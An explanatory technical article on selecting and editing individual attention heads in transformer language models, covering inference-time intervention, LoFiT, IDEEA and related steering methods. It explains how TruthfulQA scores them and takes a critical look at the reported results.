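# Selecting and fine-tuning individual attention heads to change model behavior

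## What is an attention head, and how can its output be edited?

An attention head is one of the small parallel units in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. A model with seven billion parameters may contain about a thousand heads. Since 2023 researchers have altered models' behavior by editing the outputs of a few dozen heads while leaving the original weights unchanged. Much of this work aims to make models more truthful, in the narrow sense of not repeating popular misconceptions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (ITI), which shifts the outputs of chosen heads along a direction computed from the model's activations, the numbers the network produces as it processes text. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) replaced that computation with training. Its method, localized fine-tuning (LoFiT),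 learns from examples both which heads to edit and what to add to their outputs.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a sentence, software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

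Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because Yin and colleagues ran many of their experiments on it, though it is small and old by current standards. It has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and token vectors of 4,096 numbers (*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, 2024). Its predecessor LLaMA-7B, on which Li and colleagues developed ITI, has the same dimensions (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023).

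The model first turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each of the 32 layers then adds to that vector, and after the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into next-token probabilities. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the stream at any point is just the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

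A layer makes its additions in two stages. The attention heads go first, and they are the only part of the model that carries information from one token to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately, follows them. In symbols:

$$h_t^{l+1} = h_t^l + \sum_{i=1}^{H} z_t^{(l,i)}\, W_O^{(l,i)} + m_t^l$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the residual stream at token $t$ as it enters layer $l$, $H$ is the number of heads in the layer (32), and $m_t^l$ is the MLP's addition. The most important symbol below is $z_t^{(l,i)}$, the output of head $i$ in layer $l$, which is a vector of 128 numbers in Llama 2-7B. The matrix $W_O^{(l,i)}$ turns those 128 numbers into 4,096 so that the layer can add them to the residual stream.

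The equation leaves out normalization. Llama models rescale the stream before each stage uses it, so the effect of adding a fixed vector depends somewhat on how large the stream vector already is.

### Inside one head

The recipe for a head goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A head has three matrices of its own, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. It multiplies each token's stream vector by them to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each 128 numbers long in Llama 2-7B. To compute its output at token $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key of every token up to and including $t$, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this). The output is the weighted average of the values:

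$$z_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad a_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

So the queries and keys settle which tokens the head draws on, and the values settle what it takes from them.

Vaswani and colleagues described the next step as joining the outputs of all the layer's heads end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one large matrix, the output projection. For Llama 2-7B, this vector has 32 × 128 = 4,096 entries. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is algebraically the same as a sum over heads. Cutting the output projection into 32 blocks of 128 rows, one per head, turns the single multiplication into 32 smaller ones whose results are added together. Those blocks are the $W_O^{(l,i)}$ in the layer equation.

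This algebra makes head-level editing possible. Changing $z_t^{(l,i)}$ changes exactly one term in the layer's sum and leaves the outputs of the other 31 heads in that layer unchanged. But the MLP in the same layer and every later layer take the altered stream as input, and later attention heads can carry the change to other tokens.

Llama 2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Researchers define a head's output differently, which can confuse readers who move between papers. ITI and LoFiT edit the 128 numbers before the output projection. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) work with the head's contribution after the projection, which has the full width of the residual stream. Li and colleagues also use $Q$ for the block of the output projection, while most papers use $Q$ for queries. From here on, "head output" means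 $z_t^{(l,i)}$, before the projection.

### Kinds of edit

There are four basic things one can do to a head, and they differ enormously in how many numbers someone has to find.

| Edit | Formula | Numbers to find per head in Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Add an offset | $z_t^{(l,i)} \leftarrow z_t^{(l,i)} + \alpha\, v_l^i$ | 128 |
| Scale | $z_t^{(l,i)} \leftarrow (1 + A_l^i) \odot z_t^{(l,i)}$ | 128 |
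| Switch off (ablate) | $z_t^{(l,i)} \leftarrow 0$ | none |
| Train the head's own weights | change the head's $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ | about 2.1 million |

The offset vector $v_l^i$ (unrelated to the value vectors inside the head) is the same for every text. Multiplying the edited output by the head's block of the output projection gives the head's usual contribution, $z_t^{(l,i)} W_O^{(l,i)}$, plus $\alpha\, v_l^i W_O^{(l,i)}$, a constant vector of 4,096 numbers added to the residual stream at every token the edit covers. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the intervention strength. ITI needs it because a computed direction has no natural length. LoFiT doesn't, because training sets the vector's length along with its direction. In both methods, an offset at a single head can change the stream only within the subspace that the head's output block reaches, which has at most 128 of the stream's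 4,096 dimensions.

Scaling multiplies each of the 128 entries by its own factor, an operation written $\odot$. A value of zero in $A$ leaves the entry unchanged, positive values amplify it, and values between −1 and 0 damp it. Unlike an offset, scaling depends on the text, since it barely changes a head's output on passages where that output is already close to zero. Setting every entry of $A$ to −1 removes the head's contribution entirely. This is called ablation, and researchers use it mostly to test which abilities suffer without the head.

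Training the head's own weights changes many more numbers. In Llama 2-7B, one head's slices of the query, key, value and output matrices hold 4 × 4,096 × 128 weights, roughly 16,000 times as many numbers as an offset. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) presents HeadLight, which trains only these slices for selected heads and freezes the rest of the network, in models that predict both video and a robot's actions. Each head there has 1.57 million trainable parameters, and 72 heads have 113.3 million, about 1.1% of a ten-billion-parameter model.

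Those extra parameters allow a different kind of change, because new query and key weights can redirect the head to other tokens. Editing the head's output leaves its own attention weights unchanged, so the head gathers information from the same tokens as before and only the result changes.

Training a single head's weights is more complicated in some larger models. *Attention Satisfies* (2023) notes that groups of heads in Llama 2-70B share keys and values. The model has 64 heads per layer but only 8 sets of key and value projections, so training one head's key and value weights would also alter seven other heads. Offsets and scaling still work because each head has its own output.

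### Choosing heads, then finding vectors

Yin and colleagues set out a simple frame that covers ITI, LoFiT and several related methods. An intervention is a pair $I = \langle T, V \rangle$. The set $T = \{(l_1, i_1), \dots, (l_K, i_K)\}$ lists the $K$ heads to edit, each by its layer and its number within the layer. The set $V$ holds one offset vector for each of them. At inference, when the model is in use, the edit applies at the heads in $T$ and nowhere else:

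$$z_t^{(l,i)} \leftarrow z_t^{(l,i)} + \alpha\, v_l^i \quad \text{if } (l,i) \in T$$

A function $S(l,i)$ scores every head in the model, and $T$ consists of the $K$ heads with the highest scores. ITI scores a head by how well a simple classifier can tell true answers from false ones using that head's output. LoFiT scores it by the size of the scaling vector $A_l^i$ learned for it in a short training run. In a separate step, ITI calculates $V$, while LoFiT learns it by gradient descent.

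In their main comparison, Yin and colleagues used $K = 32$ for Llama 2-7B, about 3% of the heads, so the final edit consists of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers. There are about $5 \times 10^{60}$ ways to choose 32 heads from 1,024, too many to try, so the practical approach is to score heads one by one. This assumes that the 32 heads that score best individually also form the best set of 32. That may not hold, because two heads may do the same job, or one may matter only when another changes too.

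In this frame, the selection step can be changed without changing the training step. For example, Yin and colleagues trained LoFiT's vectors at the heads that ITI selects. Training them at $K$ randomly drawn heads instead gives the random-head control, which is the cleanest test of whether careful selection helps. Some methods skip selection entirely. BitFit, an earlier fine-tuning method that Yin and colleagues fit into the same frame, learns an offset for every module that has a bias term.

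### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a network's activations to find out whether they carry some piece of information. The network itself stays frozen. For a head, the usual probe takes the form

$$p_\theta\!\left(z_t^{(l,i)}\right) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\theta \cdot z_t^{(l,i)}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is a vector of 128 learned numbers and the sigmoid function squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the question is whether a head's output distinguishes true answers from false ones. The researcher runs the model on many question-and-answer pairs with known labels, records the head output at the last token of each, fits $\theta$ on part of the data and measures accuracy on the remainder. If the labels are evenly balanced, a useless head scores about 50%. Repeating this for Llama 2-7B means 1,024 small probes, which is cheap.

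High accuracy means that a weighted sum can pick out the information from the head's output, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. Li and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier method for finding truth-related directions, saying it is unclear whether they are causal or merely correlated with the model's processing of truth. One way to test this is by editing the head's output and seeing whether the model's answers change.

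### How TruthfulQA is scored

Most of the evidence on truthfulness comes from a single benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, and invite false answers that many people believe. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues kept 437 questions after discarding any that this model consistently answered correctly, then wrote 380 more without that filter.

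Under this definition of truthfulness, a claim must be literally true of the real world, so astrological claims don't qualify. An answer counts as truthful as long as it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a truthful answer to every question. For this reason, answers are also judged separately on whether they are informative.

Head-editing papers report three scores, two of which involve no generated text at all. For MC1, each question comes with one correct answer and a handful of incorrect ones. The model computes the probability of each answer separately, as a continuation of the question, and scores 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability and 0 if it does not. MC2 allows several correct answers and gives partial credit, namely the share of the total probability that falls on the true ones:

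$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p(a)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p(a) + \sum_{a \in \text{false}} p(a)}$$

MC1 and MC2 can disagree. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 to two true answers and 0.03 to a false one. MC2 is 0.5, but MC1 is 0 if it uses the first true answer and the same false one.

*new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a later piece by the benchmark's creators, points out a flaw in the multiple-choice format. Many people now show a model all the options at once and ask it to pick. Several wrong options are often paraphrases of one another, so a model can do well by choosing the odd one out. The piece recommends using two options per question instead. The flaw matters less for the MC1 scores in *LOFIT*, since the model there never sees the options side by side.

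True × Info scores answers that the model writes itself. It multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that always declines to comment scores near zero. This product can differ from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If 60% of answers are truthful and 90% are informative, the product is 54%, but the share that are both could be anywhere from 50% to 60%. Lin and colleagues reported the share that are both, while Li and colleagues and Yin and colleagues report the product.

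True × Info scores also depend on the judge, so those reported by Li and colleagues and in *LOFIT* are not directly comparable. Lin and colleagues used human raters and also fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to imitate them. This model matched human verdicts on truth 90–96% of the time when judging answers from models outside its training data. Li and colleagues used judges of this kind. By the time of *LOFIT*, OpenAI had withdrawn that GPT-3 model, and Yin and colleagues prompted GPT-4 instead.

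Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark as a zero-shot test, with no training on its questions and no examples from it in the prompt. ITI and LoFiT instead use some of the questions to select heads and find vectors, then test on others. This is a legitimate experiment, but it is easier than the zero-shot test.

### LoRA, RED and ReFT

The natural alternatives to editing heads are other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, which adapt a model by training a small number of new parameters. Yin and colleagues compare LoFiT with three of them.

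LoRA changes weights by adding a trained correction to each selected weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few parameters to train.

RED trains a scaling factor and an offset to change hidden states, the vectors that pass through the network. Yin and colleagues compare this to combining LoFiT's scaling and offset steps without selecting heads.

ReFT also edits hidden states, but it trains a linear edit that acts only within a low-dimensional subspace. The user picks the layers, since ReFT has no procedure for deciding where to edit.

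## How does inference-time intervention work?

Unlike LoRA, RED and ReFT, which all train something inside the model, ITI leaves the model frozen and computes its edit from recorded head outputs. Li and colleagues suspected that a model can represent the right answer internally and still write a wrong one. They reported that on TruthfulQA, a probe's accuracy at sorting true answers from false ones was 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which LLaMA-7B answered correctly, and they designed ITI to try to close that gap.

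### From labelled answers to shifted heads

TruthfulQA has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. Li and colleagues joined each answer to its question, producing 5,918 labelled pairs, and ran LLaMA-7B on every pair. They recorded the outputs of all 1,024 heads at the last token, the first position where a head can attend to the complete answer.

Next they fitted one logistic probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many heads scored near chance. The best one, the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%, and most of the accurate heads sat in the early and middle layers. (Chance is slightly above 50% here, since always guessing "false" would be right about 56% of the time.)

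For each of the $K$ most accurate heads, ITI needs a direction $\theta_l^i$, a vector of length 1 that points from "false" toward "true", and $\sigma_l^i$, the standard deviation of the recorded outputs along that direction. The edit is

$$z_t^{(l,i)} \leftarrow z_t^{(l,i)} + \alpha\,\sigma_l^i\,\theta_l^i$$

so ITI's offset vector is $\sigma_l^i\theta_l^i$. Multiplying by the standard deviation puts the heads on a common scale, and a single value of $\alpha$ can then serve for all of them.

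The edit applies to every token the model generates and is the same for every text. Li and colleagues point out that a layer's combined shift can therefore be stored as a bias in its output projection, giving an edited model that runs like any other. The stored bias has a slightly different effect from ITI as restated in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026). In that version, ITI shifts the heads only at the last token position, while the bias also shifts them at every token of the question.

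Li and colleagues used half of the questions to choose heads and directions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so that no directions were tested on the questions used to find them. They had already chosen $K$ and $\alpha$ in a sweep on 81 questions, which apparently also appear in the test.

### A worked example

Suppose a head's output has two numbers instead of 128, and the recorded data consist of four answers. These figures are invented for illustration.

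- False answers: $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, with mean $(1, 0)$.
- True answers: $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 4)$, with mean $(4, 4)$.

The difference between the means is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. Projected onto $\theta$, the four outputs become 0, 1.2, 5 and 6.2, and the standard deviation of those four numbers is about 2.57. With $\alpha = 2$, the edit adds

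$$2 \times 2.57 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) \approx (3.1,\ 4.1)$$

and a new output of $(1, 1)$ becomes $(4.1, 5.1)$.

This shift is about as long as the distance between the two means, so it moves a typical false-answer output to roughly where the true-answer outputs lie. Li and colleagues used much larger shifts, with $\alpha$ between 15 and 20. When the two classes are about equally common, their means can't be more than about two standard deviations apart, so a shift of 20 standard deviations is at least ten times the distance between them. ITI therefore moves outputs far outside their usual range, rather than replacing a "false" output with a normal "true" one.

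The example also shows why a probe and the difference of means can disagree. A logistic probe fitted to these four points, with an intercept and almost no regularization, points close to $(0.24, 0.97)$. It gives very little weight to the first number, which varies within each class and so predicts the label poorly. The difference of means gives that number a lot of weight because its average differs between true and false answers.

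### Which direction should the heads move in?

Li and colleagues compared four ways to get the direction:

- The probe's own weights, which point in the direction along which the probe separates true from false.
- The difference of class means, as in the example. They call this the mass mean shift.
- Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that finds a direction without labels, by requiring its verdicts on paired statements to be logically consistent. Li and colleagues gave it one true and one false answer per question, and used labels only to decide which end of the direction was "true".
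- A random direction.

They tuned $\alpha$ separately for each. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the edit changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

| Direction (LLaMA-7B) | Best α | True × Info (%) | True (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
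| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

In the random row, a push of 20 standard deviations at every selected head barely changed the model, so the gains in the other rows don't come just from disturbing the model. Li and colleagues took this robustness as the intuition behind ITI. They reasoned that a shift at a single head can hardly disturb fluency or knowledge, but coordinated shifts at many heads can change how truthful the answers are.

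The difference of means beat the probe weights by 7.5 points and has been ITI's default ever since. I would not rely heavily on the exact margin.

 

One reason is that this edit altered predictions on ordinary text more than four times as much as the probe edit, so part of its advantage could come from being a stronger intervention. Another is noise, since the standard deviation of True × Info over five runs was 0.0495 for the difference of means. That figure is more plausibly a fraction, equal to about five percentage points, than a value in percentage points as the column heading suggests, because a single question out of 817 is worth 0.12 points.

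Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with the harder-push problem by setting every direction's strength so that it disturbed neutral sentences equally. They worked on the residual stream of three newer models, not on heads, and compared a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, and $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the activations vary within each class. A very large $\lambda$ recovers the difference of means, while smaller values give less weight to noisy dimensions, as a good classifier does. For truthfulness, the direction that best detected true answers shifted the model's preference for them only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. No direction in the family clearly beat the difference of means, which supports ITI's default, at least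 for truthfulness. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means.

A likely explanation is that probes put weight on differences that barely affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by restricting probes to the directions with the largest downstream effect. The restricted probes steered far better, and their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

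Steering a head along an accurate direction can have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered accurate heads one at a time in three models and found that this happened reliably with some of them. For example, one head in Qwen 2.5 14B separated wealth-seeking answers from others almost perfectly, but adding its wealth-seeking direction made the model less wealth-seeking. ITI moves all its heads toward "true", so some of them may counteract the rest.

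Torop and colleagues shift one head's output and measure the effect on later heads that also detect the concept. If the later heads' outputs move away from the concept on average, the method reverses the sign for the head being tested. This test requires no generated text. It identified these inverted heads with 81% accuracy, and the corrected version of ITI beat ordinary ITI in 27 of 30 experiments. On TruthfulQA with Gemma 3 12B, ordinary ITI left the truthfulness score unchanged at 0.71, while the corrected version raised it to 0.82. When the researchers tried to make the same model less truthful, ordinary ITI raised the score to 0.75.

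### Does the model know more than it tells?

Li and colleagues don't show how they calculated the 40-point gap. Their best probe scored 83.3%, and 31.6% of LLaMA-7B's own answers were true, so those two figures differ by about 52 points.

The two numbers measure different tasks. A probe classifies a finished answer as true or false, so guessing is right about half the time, whereas the model has to come up with an answer itself. Suppose a judge is right about each answer 83.3% of the time, independently. It would label one true and four false answers all correctly only 40% of the time, since $0.833^5 \approx 0.40$. LLaMA-7B gave the true answer the highest probability on 25.7% of questions. The comparison is rough, because ranking the true answer first is easier than labelling all five correctly, but it shows that the difference in format could account for much of the gap.

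The probes also learned from thousands of labelled TruthfulQA answers, and the true answers share recognizable patterns. Many are flat denials, such as "nothing happens if you walk under a ladder" or "there is no place where it rains all the time". A probe could do fairly well by detecting denials, even if the model represented nothing about ladders or rain.

Steering shows that the directions affect what the model writes. Before the edit, the model said that you will die if you sleep with your head to the north. Afterwards, it said that doing so will cause no harm. But the edit doesn't reliably bring out a stored fact. When asked where it never stops raining, the model answered the rain forest without ITI and the desert with it. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model some representation of real-world truth, but they don't claim to understand what ITI does to it. The evidence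 supports the weaker claim that some head outputs carry information that correlates with truth on TruthfulQA, and that shifting them makes the answers true more often.

Sadeghi and Becker ran a more direct test of hidden knowledge. They collected factual questions that a model answered wrongly at first but correctly in at least one of five further samples, so a right answer was within reach. They then steered the models toward "unknown", a direction associated with having no correct answer available. This corrected 3–11% of the answers, depending on the model, while random directions corrected 6–9%. They interpret the corrections as small shifts between answers that were almost equally likely, not as retrieval of the fact. However, they tested only 33 to 71 questions per model and didn't use ITI's direction.

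Results on other tasks also show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee effective steering. *RealControlBench* (2026) applied ITI to instruction following. On a task that required a fixed ending, probes on 650 heads classified the validation examples perfectly, but ITI scored 0.0%. Because so many heads tied, probe accuracy couldn't determine which 48 to edit. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly reports that steering along the probes' directions corrected no hallucinations.

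Steering heads also looks unpromising for reasoning so far. *COMPASS* (2026) uses ITI's formula but measures head activations at the last token of the problem, before the model starts writing, and compares problems the model went on to solve with problems it got wrong. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested head edits based on the same kind of comparison and found no consistent benefit. In one setting with 256 problems, steering improved 3 outcomes and worsened 7.

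### Making the direction depend on the input

ITI adds the same vector whatever the question, which might be too simple. When Li and colleagues fitted a second probe to a head and forced it to be perpendicular to the first, it still did better than chance, so the information about truth doesn't lie along a single direction.

Several later methods adapt the edit to the text. *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (2024) selects the most influential activation entries and scales the edit by the input's activations. *TruthFlow* (2025) trains a separate generative model to produce a correction for each question and applies it to a layer's hidden state instead of to heads. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) uses a classifier to decide when to steer.

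The closest successor to ITI is *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which replaces ITI's single direction per head with a small set of directions. It keeps the probes, the top-$K$ selection and the scaling by standard deviation, and it needs no gradient training.

For each head, IDEEA sorts the recorded outputs for true answers into two to six clusters, and does the same for false answers. It then pairs each false cluster with a different true cluster. Subtracting the center of the false cluster from the center of the true one gives a possible direction for each pair. With five clusters of each kind, there are 120 ways to pair them all. IDEEA chooses the one whose directions are most nearly parallel, because they should all represent the same concept.

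While the model writes, IDEEA chooses one of these directions at each selected head by comparing them with the head's current output. Wang and colleagues tested two rules:

- **Min-perp** takes the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current output. The aim is to add the concept while turning the output as little as possible, so that the rest of its content survives.
- **Nearest-cluster** finds the cluster center closest to the current output, whether true or false, and uses the direction of the pair to which that cluster belongs.

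Because the choice can change from token to token, nobody can store the edit as a fixed bias, as they can with ITI.

Wang and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on TruthfulQA, using two fine-tuned Llama 2-7B models as judges. The strongest competing method was spectral editing of activations (SEA). It projects the residual stream onto components associated with the desired behavior and applies the same projections to every input. The table gives True × Info in percent.

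| Model | No edit | ITI | SEA | IDEEA (min-perp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 27.1 | 57.2 |

Min-perp beats ITI on four of the six models. On the other two, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, nearest-cluster scores highest. The average relative gain over the unedited model is 34.2% for min-perp, 28.5% for nearest-cluster, 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for ITI.

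Those averages somewhat overstate IDEEA's gains, because Gemma 2 2B starts so low that doubling its score dominates the mean. Without that model, min-perp's average gain drops to about 20%, slightly below SEA's 21%. The paper's headline figure, a 9.9% average improvement over the best input-independent baseline, also appears to leave SEA out. The comparison may also understate ITI's performance. Wang and colleagues tried strengths only up to 6, and ITI did best at 6 on three of the six models, so a stronger edit might have done better.

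Wang and colleagues argue that a single direction tends to push a model into refusals, which count as truthful but uninformative. In their main example, Llama 2 7B, refusals actually fell under ITI, from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while other uninformative answers rose from about 0.5% to 14.5%. Min-perp produced fewer of both than ITI, with 8.1% refusals and about 7% other uninformative answers, so it has a practical advantage even if the explanation is incomplete.

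The pairing step seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues dropped it and matched each output separately to its nearest true cluster and its nearest false cluster, scores fell on all six models, by 3.3 points on average compared with nearest-cluster. Letting the number of clusters vary from head to head lowered scores by about another 4 points.

On tasks other than truthfulness, which were tested only on Llama 3 8B, the advantage over ITI varied. In a game about dividing money, nearest-cluster raised the targeted social traits by 292% on average, compared with 262% for min-perp, 269% for ITI and 272% for a system prompt that simply named the trait. Min-perp turned left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones 50.6% of the time, compared with 36.6% for ITI. Nearest-cluster made 84.7% of responses to malicious prompts safe, compared with 79.1% for ITI. Steering with a feature from a sparse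 autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into interpretable parts, did better than both, at 91.7%.

ITI and IDEEA both compute their directions from an unedited model, but once an edit changes an early layer, heads in later layers receive altered inputs. IDEEA's clusters may then no longer match the outputs it classifies. Wang and colleagues haven't measured how large this drift is, but they suggest that future methods account for earlier edits when choosing a direction.

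## How can the edits to the heads be learned?

Training the edits by gradient descent avoids the mismatch between early edits and later heads in ITI and IDEEA, because each training step runs the model with every edit in place, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts all the edits together. Training also requires choosing a loss and guarding against overfitting, which is a real risk with a few hundred examples or fewer.

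The three main designs learn the edits differently. LoFiT picks heads in one training run and learns their offsets in another, while joint localization and activation editing (JoLA) does both in a single run. Attention head reweighting trains just one number per head.

### LoFiT's two training runs

In the first run, Yin and colleagues give every head in the model a scaling vector $A_l^i$, with one entry for each number in the head's output. The entries start as random values very close to zero, so the model initially behaves almost exactly as before. The original weights stay frozen, and training minimizes

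$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(A) + \lambda \sum_{l,i} \lVert A_l^i \rVert_1$$

where the model computes the task loss with every head output rescaled to $(1 + A_l^i) \odot z_t^{(l,i)}$. The second term is an L1 penalty. It adds up the absolute values of all the entries and multiplies the total by $\lambda$, which Yin and colleagues set between 0.0005 and 0.005. Every departure from zero costs something, so a head ends up with a large vector only if rescaling it reduces the task loss enough to cover the cost. The head's score is the norm of its vector, $S(l,i) = \lVert A_l^i \rVert$.

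LoFiT then keeps the top $K$ heads and discards the scales. The second run starts from the original model, adds an offset vector $v_l^i$, initialized near zero, at each selected head, and trains these vectors on the same examples without the L1 penalty. The offsets are the only change in the finished model. Since training adds the same offset at every token, a bias in the layer's output projection can reproduce the trained edit exactly.

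Yin and colleagues used two different task losses. Two of their datasets have a single correct answer per question. CLUTRR asks for the relationship between two characters in a short story about a family, and MQuAKE asks questions whose answers depend on a made-up fact in the prompt. For these, they used cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

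Here $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer. The loss falls as the model gives those tokens higher probabilities.

For TruthfulQA they used direct preference optimization (DPO), because Li and colleagues had found ordinary supervised fine-tuning ineffective on that benchmark. Each DPO example pairs a true answer $y^+$ with a false answer $y^-$ to the same question:

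$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The edited model gives the probabilities $p$, the unedited model gives $p_0$, and Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. Before training, the two models agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the edits double the probability of the true answer and halve that of the false one, the loss falls to about 0.41. DPO therefore trains something very close to what MC1 scores, which is whether a true answer is more probable than false ones. It doesn't directly train the model to write good answers of its own.

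Yin and colleagues used small training sets, none larger than 500 examples. These included 326 questions from TruthfulQA, 300 from CLUTRR and 134 from MQuAKE, with separate questions for validation and testing. They made five passes through the data in batches of eight, which is only about 85 updates per run for MQuAKE. Everything fit on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

In Llama 2-7B, the first run trains 1,024 × 128 = 131,072 scales. The second trains 4,096 offsets with $K = 32$, or 12,288 with $K = 96$, the setting that Yin and colleagues used to compare LoFiT with LoRA, RED and ReFT. They report that LoFiT modifies 20 to 200 times fewer parameters than those methods, but they count only the 12,288 numbers in the finished model. With $K = 96$, the two runs together train 143,360 numbers, which is 55% of RED's 262,144 and 3.4% of LoRA's 4.19 million. Yin and colleagues give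 roughly these percentages in a footnote.

### Why choose heads by their scales?

Yin and colleagues select heads by training scales, which they discard before training offsets. They also tried selecting heads by training an offset at every head and keeping the heads with the longest offsets, but found this less effective. They suggest that scales are less prone to overfitting, because a scale can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces, whereas an offset adds something new to its output.

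The evidence for choosing heads by their scales rather than their offsets is fairly thin. Across three models and three tasks, offsets trained at the heads with the largest scales averaged 73.4%, compared with 69.9% at the heads with the largest offsets. More than half of that difference comes from TruthfulQA on Llama 2-13B, where the scores were 56.7% and 40.1%. In the other eight comparisons, the average advantage was 1.8 points, and choosing by offsets did better in two of them.

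A little calculus shows how the two scores differ. Near the start of training, the gradients for entry $j$ of a head's scaling vector and offset vector are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_j} = \sum_t z_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{t,j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{t,j}}$$

with the sums running over all the tokens where the edit applies. The only difference is that the scale's gradient weights each token by the head's current output there. Consider two invented entries, each recorded on two texts. The slopes are the derivatives of the loss, so a negative slope means that raising the entry would help.

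| | Output on the two texts | Slope of the loss | Gradient for a scale | Gradient for an offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry P | 3 and −3 | −1 and +1 | −6 | 0 |
| Entry Q | 0.1 and 0.1 | −1 and −1 | −0.2 | −2 |

Entry P already differs usefully between the two texts, and the model would do better if the difference were larger. Scaling can increase the difference, but an offset adds the same amount on both texts, so it hurts on one as much as it helps on the other. Entry Q is close to zero, and the model would do better if it were higher everywhere. An offset can raise it, but scaling would barely change it because it is so small.

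Choosing heads by their scales therefore favors those whose outputs already vary usefully with the text. This fits Yin and colleagues' explanation, but it is also a weakness in the design, because LoFiT could choose a head for entries like P and then train an offset there that, at least initially, brings no improvement.

### Reading the offsets as words

Yin and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine what the trained offsets represent. This technique multiplies the vector that an offset adds to the residual stream by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final vector into next-token scores, then lists the highest-scoring tokens.

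After Llama 2-7B is trained on CLUTRR, some offsets decode to family words. The top ten tokens for head 7 in layer 19 include "cousin", "father", "uncle", "brother" and "sister". The offset for head 26 in layer 22 decodes to "parent", the fragment "ancest", and the Spanish and French words for "father". With TruthfulQA as the training data, one offset decodes mainly to "except", "rare" and "rarely", and another to "actual", "Actually" and fragments such as "orno" and "BCETO".

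Yin and colleagues point out that some of the family words, such as "founder" and "descend", don't appear in the training data. They take this as a sign that the offsets represent general concepts. However, related words tend to have similar vectors in the output matrix, so an offset that raises the score of "father" would probably raise the scores of related words too.

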